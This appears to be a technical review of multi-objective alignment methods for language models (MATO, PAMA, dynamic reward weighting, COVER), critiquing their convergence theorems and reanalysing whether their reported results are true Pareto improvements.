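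In a repeated game, if the weights are chosen with low regret and the policy player responds as well as possible to them in every round, the average of the policy player's choices approximates the max-min solution, meaning its worst score is close to the best achievable. This result requires the same game in every round. In decoding, each token changes the prefix, so the next round has different options with different consequences, and averaging over rounds does not solve any single game. Regret also compares different weights on the same text, even though different weights would have led to different text.

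The inequality still holds when the prefix changes, because it applies to any sequence of costs. A modified MATO could use it if the running sums recorded each objective's expected gain over π0, computed with exact values, and the decoder sampled from the tilt with the current weights. The tilt never lowers the weighted sum, so the total weighted gain would be at least zero. The inequality would then imply that no objective could fall by more than τ log K + N B²/(8τ) over the response.

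For four objectives, 13 blocks and gains that differ by at most 0.1 per block, the best τ is about 0.11 and the largest possible loss is 0.30. Maximizing the smallest gain at every step gives a stronger guarantee, since it allows no expected loss. MATO as published does not guarantee even the 0.30 bound, because its sums record surrogate rewards for sampled tokens instead of expected gains.

### The main experiment

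The test queries come from Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They attached three different sets of preferences to each of 315 instructions from five benchmarks, giving 945 queries. After human checks, they removed 2.5% as substandard, leaving 921. Luo and colleagues report using 945, which matches the number before this filtering.

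Each query has four preferences, one each for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. The preferences are worded to fit the query. For a question about a trip to Okinawa, for example, one preference describes a user who knows basic travel norms but is new to the island. The initial weights are always equal, so this experiment doesn't test whether MATO follows unequal weights.

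The baselines put all four preferences into one prompt. "Preference prompt" does only that, while OPAD, Amulet, Linear Alignment and CoS also use the prompt to adjust the token probabilities. Linear Alignment and CoS, like OPAD, compare the model's output with and without the preferences. The table shows the average and worst preference scores from both judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for OPAD followed by MATO:

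| Model | Average, GPT-4o | Worst, GPT-4o | Average, Claude | Worst, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.97, 2.99 | 1.80, 1.87 | 2.52, 2.55 | 1.50, 1.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.28, 4.30 | 3.39, 3.42 | 3.70, 3.70 | 2.57, 2.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.99, 3.23 | 1.88, 2.25 | 2.59, 2.64 | 1.67, 1.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.03, 4.08 | 3.10, 3.22 | 3.40, 3.45 | 2.33, 2.40 |

MATO does at least as well as OPAD in every comparison, and its lead varies by model. With GPT-4o as the judge, MATO leads by 0.37 on the worst score for Llama-3.2-1B, but by only 0.03 on the worst score and 0.02 on the average for Qwen3-8B.

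The lead of 0.37 shrinks with a different grader or a stronger baseline. When Claude graded the same systems, the lead was only 0.05. OPAD is also a weak baseline for this model. With GPT-4o as the grader, Linear Alignment has a worst score of 2.11, which reduces MATO's lead to 0.14, and the preference prompt alone has a higher average than OPAD (3.07 against 2.99).

For the larger models, most of the benefit comes from stating the preferences in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the average rises from 3.66 with no preferences to 4.19 with the preference prompt and 4.30 with MATO, so the prompt accounts for 83% of the total gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, it accounts for 85%. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with OPAD, which helped most on mid-sized models and less on larger ones that already followed instructions well.

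Luo and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, they fixed the random seed and the results are deterministic. A fixed seed makes an experiment repeatable, but another seed or set of queries could give a different result. If the difference between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across queries, its average over 945 queries has a standard error of 0.03. Queries that share an instruction are probably not independent, which at worst raises the standard error to nearly 0.06. On these assumptions, the gain of 0.37 is far too large to be chance, 0.12 is probably real, and 0.03 could easily be chance.

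Across four models, two judges and three metrics, MATO scores highest in 22 of 24 comparisons and ties for highest in the other two. This is good evidence of a small general advantage over these baselines. It is weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would give, because the judges graded the same systems on the same queries and the metrics overlap.

### How much the changing weights contribute

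In an ablation on Qwen3-0.6B, removing the reweighting lowers the worst score from 1.87 to 1.80 and the average from 2.99 to 2.88. Removing the 80 updates as well lowers the worst score to 1.62, about the same as with the preference prompt (1.64).

The updates alone therefore raise the worst score by 0.18, and dynamic weighting adds another 0.07. Since the updates apply only a constant power, most of the gain comes from amplification that treats every objective alike. The additional 0.07 is the evidence for dynamic weights, and it is borderline given the standard errors above. Luo and colleagues say they used a subset of the data for this ablation, but the scores for full MATO are identical to those on the full set, so the sample size is unclear.

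The method of adding up the surrogate rewards also matters. The alternative to the plain sum mentioned earlier raised the average score and lowered the worst one, and these effects were similar in size to those of reweighting.

To check the surrogate rewards, Luo and colleagues compared them with the judges' scores and found a ranking accuracy of 0.66 to 0.72. Guessing would give 0.5, so the rewards are informative, but they put roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. If the test ranked responses separately for each preference, it couldn't detect constant offsets between preferences. For example, adding 2 to every conciseness sum wouldn't change the accuracy for conciseness, but it could move the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.12 and 0.88.

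The paper's plots of a response in progress have a similar limit. With equal weights on expertise and accessibility, the two running sums stay close together as the weights adjust. This shows that the weight rule balances the sums, but only a judge or a reader can tell whether the response is equally good for experts and beginners.

### More objectives, unequal weights and cost

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of preferences from 2 to 10. Average scores generally fell for every method as the number grew, but MATO's average stayed above the baselines' throughout. This suggests that separate prompts help, at least on average, when there are many preferences.

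Another experiment tested unequal weights on helpfulness and humor, using Anthropic's dialogue prompts. Two reward models scored the responses at six weightings. MATO had a better Pareto front than the other training-free methods, which often responded poorly to weights written into a prompt. Methods that train on the two rewards moved more smoothly between them but generally scored lower.

Moving along a front trades one preference for another. For example, when asked for a story about nuclear physics with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, MATO produces a story that explains the strong nuclear force, fission and fusion. With 0.7 on humor, the story is about a scientist who tries to power his neighborhood with breakfast cereal. It is funnier, but it mentions uranium and a particle accelerator without explaining any physics.

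MATO is slow, taking 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.15 for Amulet, 0.10 for OPAD and 0.05 for a model trained on the preferences. A 500-token response would take 80 seconds with MATO and 25 with the trained model. With four preferences, MATO needs six next-token distributions at every step: one without preferences, one with all of them, and one for each. It can compute these in parallel. The time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, but a single power could replace those updates.

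### What the scores support

The results support a claim about averages. MATO raises the average preference score by 0.41 to 0.72 over the unmodified model, as judged by GPT-4o, and raises the worst score on all four models under both judges. Much of this gain comes from stating the preferences, and MATO usually adds a little more.

These gains don't establish a Pareto improvement, even on average. On Qwen3-8B, MATO's lead of 0.02 over OPAD is a total of 0.08 points per query across four preferences. A gain of 0.5 on one preference and losses of 0.14 on each of the other three would produce the same lead. The worst score doesn't rule this out either. In one comparison, MATO averages above 4.0 in all four areas, but this doesn't show that it improved in each of them.

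Luo and colleagues also measured whether the response answers the question, and on Qwen3-0.6B MATO scored 0.02 below the base model. If answering the question is one of the objectives, MATO is not a Pareto improvement over the base model on the raw scores. The loss is small enough to be due to chance, and MATO would probably pass a test with a margin of 0.1. The loss is also far smaller than OPAD's loss of 0.50 on Llama-3.1-8B.

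The existing grades could support a much better test without any new responses. The preferences fall into 18 narrower categories, such as conciseness, tone and accuracy, so each judge's 3,780 grades would average 210 per category. With a standard deviation of 1 point, each category's difference from a baseline would have a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to detect a category that loses a quarter of a point, but not to confirm that all 18 each lose less than 0.1.

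## Dynamic weights in training: convergence theorems and observed results

MATO's only theorem is about its weights, so we can't use it to predict what happens to the objectives. Training is a useful comparison because several methods that change the weights between parameter updates have theorems about where training converges, and researchers have tested these methods on the same tasks.

### PAMA: minimum-norm weights computed from rewards

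Minimum-norm weights improve every objective at once where possible, but finding them in training takes a lot of computation, O(K²d) for K objectives and d parameters. PAMA (Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment), which He and Maghsudi published in August 2025, reduces this to O(K) by using advantages instead of gradients. A response's advantage is how far it scores above the current model's expected score.

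Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and K reward functions score it.
2. The program computes the response's advantage on each objective and replaces negative advantages with zero.
3. It finds the weights that minimize the square of the weighted sum of these advantages.
4. It raises the probability of the response in proportion to that weighted sum, up to a limit.

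The shortcut works because, for a single response, each objective's gradient is its advantage times a factor that all the objectives share. Minimizing the weighted advantage therefore minimizes an upper bound on the length of the weighted gradient. The program needs only one backward pass through the network, and He and Maghsudi trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single workstation GPU.

The solution to step 3 puts all the weight on the objective with the smallest advantage. If a response has advantages of 3 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5. If a response is below expectation on any objective, its advantage on that objective becomes zero, so the weighted sum is zero and the model learns nothing from the response.

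This can stop training when every objective could still improve. Suppose three responses are equally likely:

| Response | Advantages | After removing negatives | PAMA's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2, −1 | 2, 0 | 0 |
| b | −1, +2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| c | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Moving probability from c to both a and b would improve both objectives, and ordinary training with equal weights does exactly that. PAMA makes no change if it applies the formula to each response separately, as the published algorithm appears to do. (This example is new here.)

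### Convergence to a Pareto-stationary point

He and Maghsudi state a theorem that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point if the losses are smooth, the rewards bounded and the learning rate small enough. Parameters θ are Pareto stationary if there are weights for which the objectives' gradients cancel:

w₁ ∇J₁(θ) + … + w_K ∇J_K(θ) = 0

At a Pareto stationary point, no small change to the parameters can improve every objective at first order. He and Maghsudi describe such a point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but that description is closer to Pareto optimality, a much stronger property.

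A Pareto-stationary model can be very bad. Training uses differences between sampled responses, so it can barely improve a model that almost always writes the same useless response. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the model writes the useless one with probability p. Each objective's gradient with respect to the log-odds is then p(1 − p) times the difference in the responses' scores. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. As p approaches 1, every objective's gradient approaches zero, even if the other response is better on all of them.

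A Pareto-stationary model can also be worse than the starting model on some objective. For example, training with fixed weights can lower an objective, but if it converges, the weighted sum of the gradients is zero, so the final model still meets the definition above. Exact minimum-norm training with small enough steps would avoid such losses, because each step improves every objective. A theorem that only shows convergence to a Pareto-stationary point doesn't rule them out.

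The proof of PAMA's theorem wrongly treats the policy as a single number, as if training could change the probability of only one response. Once the negative advantages are removed, raising that probability can't hurt any objective, so the objectives never conflict. With three responses, the objectives can conflict, and in the example above PAMA stops at a point that isn't Pareto stationary. The last step of the proof also fails, because its lower bound on an objective's progress is proportional to that objective's advantage minus the smallest advantage. This difference is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage, so the bound doesn't prove that the updates shrink.

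In He and Maghsudi's own experiments, PAMA did well on small models. They compared it with fixed weights and with a method they call MGDA-UB, which applies the same formula without removing negative advantages. All the objectives are rewards, including the one for length, which favors longer responses:

| Model | Objective | MGDA-UB | Fixed weights | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
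| GPT-2 | length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA is a Pareto improvement over both alternatives. On LLaMA-2, where He and Maghsudi used a single random seed, it has the best harmlessness score but the worst length score, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

### Dynamic reward weighting

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods and reports that their results Pareto-dominate those from fixed weights.

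The hypervolume-guided method is for users who already know what weights they want. After each update, the program tests the model on validation problems and calculates how much hypervolume its scores add to those of earlier checkpoints. It then multiplies every reward in the next update by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. The multiplier changes how strongly the model learns but not the relative weights of the objectives. Under standard GRPO, it should have no effect, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any common multiplier.

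The gradient-based method does change the relative weights. It calculates each objective's influence as the inner product of that objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. It then multiplies each weight by exp(η × influence/μ), where η is a learning rate and μ controls how quickly the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others.

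This rule is close to the opposite of max-min. Lu and colleagues derive it by choosing the weights that most improve the unweighted total of the objectives at the next step, so an objective that conflicts with the others can lose weight. The Wi-Fi prefix illustrates the risk, with the covariance matrix in place of the inner products of gradients. Helpfulness has an influence of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and conciseness has −1.5 + 4.5 = 3. With η/μ = 0.1, equal weights become 0.43 for helpfulness and 0.57 for conciseness. A small tilt would then raise conciseness by 1.95 per unit instead of 1.5, but helpfulness would fall by 0.22 per unit instead of holding steady.

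The method's convergence theorem shows that if the learning rates have a finite sum, the ratio between any two weights stays below some limit, so no weight shrinks to zero. It doesn't show that any objective improves.

In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems with three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. The rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity were each 0 or 1, and a response counted as clear if it showed explicit steps. They compared each method with three sets of fixed weights: one emphasizing accuracy, one weighting all objectives equally, and one emphasizing conciseness and clarity.

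The hypervolume-guided method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons and traded one objective for another in the remaining five. The gradient-based method matched or beat fixed weights on every objective in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth its accuracy was 0.01 lower.

But that result depends on the training settings. The gradient-based experiments used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively turned off the usual limit on the size of each update. Fixed weights often did worse under these settings than in the hypervolume experiments. The table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity:

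| Algorithm | Equal weights, hypervolume settings | Equal weights, gradient settings | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.830, 861, 0.960 | 0.836, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.798, 872, 0.994 | 0.760, 1336, 0.850 | 0.802, 1202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.820, 720, 0.940 | 0.820, 847, 0.937 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 |

With GRPO and RLOO, the gradient-based method still beats the better-tuned equal weights in the first column, but with REINFORCE its responses are 330 tokens longer and less clear than those from equal weights. Fixed weights that emphasize conciseness and clarity reached 0.837, 650 and 0.970 with GRPO under the hypervolume settings, a result the gradient-based method doesn't dominate.

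The accuracy differences are mostly too small to trust. Even if measured on all 500 problems, an accuracy of 0.83 would have a standard error of 0.017. Each figure is also an average over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, and Lu and colleagues caution that a better average doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality.

The gradient-based method reached its Pareto front in about six fewer steps than fixed weights, out of roughly 70. However, its runs averaged 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume-guided method on the same hardware.

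Lu and colleagues also found that dynamic weights gave better trade-offs than fixed weights on algebra and database-query tasks and with three other model families. Gains were limited on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses were consistently less accurate.

### Nine weighting algorithms on the same task

Lu and Jiang, who both worked on dynamic reward weighting, later compared nine algorithms under the same training procedure. Five combine rewards: equal fixed weights, PAMA, dynamic reward weighting, a Lagrangian method and smooth Tchebycheff weighting. The Lagrangian method raises the weight of any objective below a set target, and smooth Tchebycheff weighting favors the objectives furthest from their best scores so far. The other four combine gradients. MGDA uses the minimum-norm weights, and GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO balance the objectives in other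 ways.

Interference here means that an objective falls well below its own peak while another objective improves. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine algorithms lost accuracy while making responses shorter and clearer, and PAMA failed to learn the task. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, seven improved all three objectives, only equal weights showed interference, and PAMA again failed to learn.

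Whether these results count as Pareto improvements depends on the baseline. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three runs where training took place, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Clarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |
| Dynamic reward weighting | 0.361 | 0.994 | 112 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |

All the trained models are far better than the untrained one. But with equal weights, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 early in training and then fell by 0.141, so the final model is not a Pareto improvement over the earlier checkpoint. Accuracy fell by only 0.059 when it was the sole objective, which suggests that most of the drop came from training on several objectives at once. Dynamic reward weighting did no better than equal weights here.

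Every method except PAMA, which barely changed the model, lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of the same model from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46. Those methods therefore did not achieve a Pareto improvement even over the starting model.

MGDA had the largest drop on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, with accuracy falling by 0.42 from its peak, although its theory gives the most direct guarantee of common improvement. The measured gradients rarely conflicted, so gradient conflict doesn't explain the drop. A more likely cause is that minimum-norm weights favor objectives with short gradients. Once clarity is near its maximum, its gradient is close to zero, so it can receive almost all the weight and leave little for accuracy. The combined gradient is then also very short, and sampling noise can easily outweigh it.

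PAMA's rule for combining advantages could partly explain its failure. Only 2% of the base model's responses were correct before training, so at most about 2% could score above expectation on all three objectives and contribute to training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned model started with 48% accuracy and also barely changed. PAMA's own experiments mostly used graded rewards and only two objectives, which should make responses that score above expectation on every objective more common.

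PAMA also did badly in the earlier experiments by Lu and colleagues. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, it reached an accuracy of 0.360 with 1,936-token responses, close to the 2,048-token limit. Lu and colleagues implemented PAMA from its paper because the code wasn't public, so a difference in implementation may have contributed. The two studies also share authors, so they are not fully independent tests.

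These failures are consistent with a correct theorem about Pareto stationarity, since a model can stop learning at a stationary point with poor scores. But they show that PAMA's assumptions leave out factors that matter in practice. The proof doesn't account for conflicting responses or sampling noise, and it doesn't require useful responses to be common enough to learn from.

### COVER: keeping each covariance above a floor

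Lu and Jiang use their covariance law as a warning signal in COVER (Covariance-floor Enforced Reweighting). For each prompt, the program measures the covariance between an objective's reward and how strongly the update pushes each response's probability up or down. It averages this over the batch and smooths it over time. If the smoothed covariance is below a target, the rule raises the objective's weight:

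log wₖ ← log wₖ + 0.05 × (target − smoothed covariance)

If an objective's covariance is at or above its target, COVER doesn't change that objective's weight, so when every objective meets its target, COVER is the same as training with fixed weights. The rule never lowers a weight, though an objective's share of the total falls when another weight rises.

The target has to be positive because waiting for a negative covariance would often be too late. On MATH-500, under 1% of prompts had a negative covariance on any objective, but accuracy still fell. One likely reason is that many prompts have no variation in accuracy. If every sampled response to a hard problem is wrong, the covariance for accuracy is zero, and the update rewards only brevity and clarity. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to give shorter responses to those problems can also make it less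 accurate on others.

The results on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base depend heavily on the target for accuracy:

| Target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

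With the highest target, COVER cuts the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness is 0.10 lower. The difference between the two drops is a little over two standard errors, with only three runs per setting. At a target of 0.15, the default in the paper's list of settings, COVER gives no benefit. A single run in the paper's main comparison lost only 0.04, so results vary a lot between runs.

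At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. At 0.40, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight. The best result therefore came from a steady shift towards accuracy, and a larger fixed weight on accuracy might work as well.

Lu and Jiang made a similar comparison on IFEval, a test of instruction following. They trained a new run with the weights fixed at COVER's averages over training. COVER scored higher than the fixed-weight run on following constraints (0.714 against 0.676) and conciseness (0.890 against 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). Changing the weights during training altered the trade-off without improving every objective.

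On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the pass rate fell during training with both methods, from 0.565 to 0.475 with COVER and to 0.424 with equal weights. COVER scored lower than equal weights on conciseness, at 0.720 against 0.864.

COVER changes weights too slowly to respond to a sudden collapse in a score. If the covariance is 0.1 below its target, the weight grows by about 0.5% per step and takes roughly 139 steps to double. On XSum, a news summarization task, the coverage score (how much of a reference summary the model reproduces) fell by almost half in the first ten steps. By the end it had fallen from 0.25 to 0.05, the same final score as with equal weights, as the summaries shrank to about four tokens.

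COVER did best on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where accuracy in a single run fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.20 for equal weights, and ended higher than with any other method. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that when COVER slows an objective's decline, it gives up some conciseness and so does not produce a Pareto improvement.

### Why the model matters

Size alone does not explain the difference between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Under dynamic reward weighting, accuracy again fell on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 0.67 to 0.51, but rose on Qwen3-8B-Base, from 0.31 to 0.80. The best COVER setting also changed with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 reduced the drop in accuracy over the first 210 steps from 0.357 to 0.187, but a target of 0.40, which worked best at 1.5 billion parameters, increased the drop to 0.493.

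Lu and Jiang explain this with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Let F be the expected weighted score and F* its highest possible value. The condition is

½ ‖∇F‖² ≥ μ (F* − F)

for some positive μ. A model far from the best score then has a large gradient, so training can't stall at a poor solution. Their formula for μ gives a higher value if the model already assigns a high probability to the best response, if that response has a high weighted score, and if the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce each other. Models differ in all these respects, so the same procedure could succeed on one and stall on another, at a solution that favors the easy objectives.

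This is plausible as an intuition, but the theorem doesn't support it, because its μ can never be positive. (This calculation is new here.) The formula is

μ = (1/2B) × (p/(1 − p) × s*γ − 2Bσ)

where p is the probability of the best response, s* is its weighted score, B is the largest possible score, σ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters, and γ is a lower bound on the gradient from the best response. The theorem assumes that no token has a probability above 1 − ε. For a response of L tokens, p/(1 − p) is then at most 1/(Lε), while γ is at most εσ√(2L). Their product with s* is at most Bσ√(2/L), which is always less than the 2Bσ that the formula subtracts. With a negative μ, the inequality holds for any function and guarantees nothing.

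Even a positive μ would guarantee progress only on the weighted score, not on each objective. Lu and Jiang also say that some quantities in the theorem take too much computation for modern models, and that a training method based on an approximation didn't give the gains they hoped for.

A simpler explanation is that the models may differ mainly in how far training shortens their reasoning. Four of the five larger models ended with responses of about 100 tokens, and all four lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens, probably enough to work through a problem. With equal weights, the smaller Qwen3 model lost accuracy as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens.

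The conciseness reward encourages this shortening without limit. A response scores 1 if it is shorter than the average of all earlier training responses, and this threshold falls as the model's responses get shorter. All six datasets in the study included this reward. A fixed length limit might have prevented some of the losses, and objectives that don't depend on length might interfere less.
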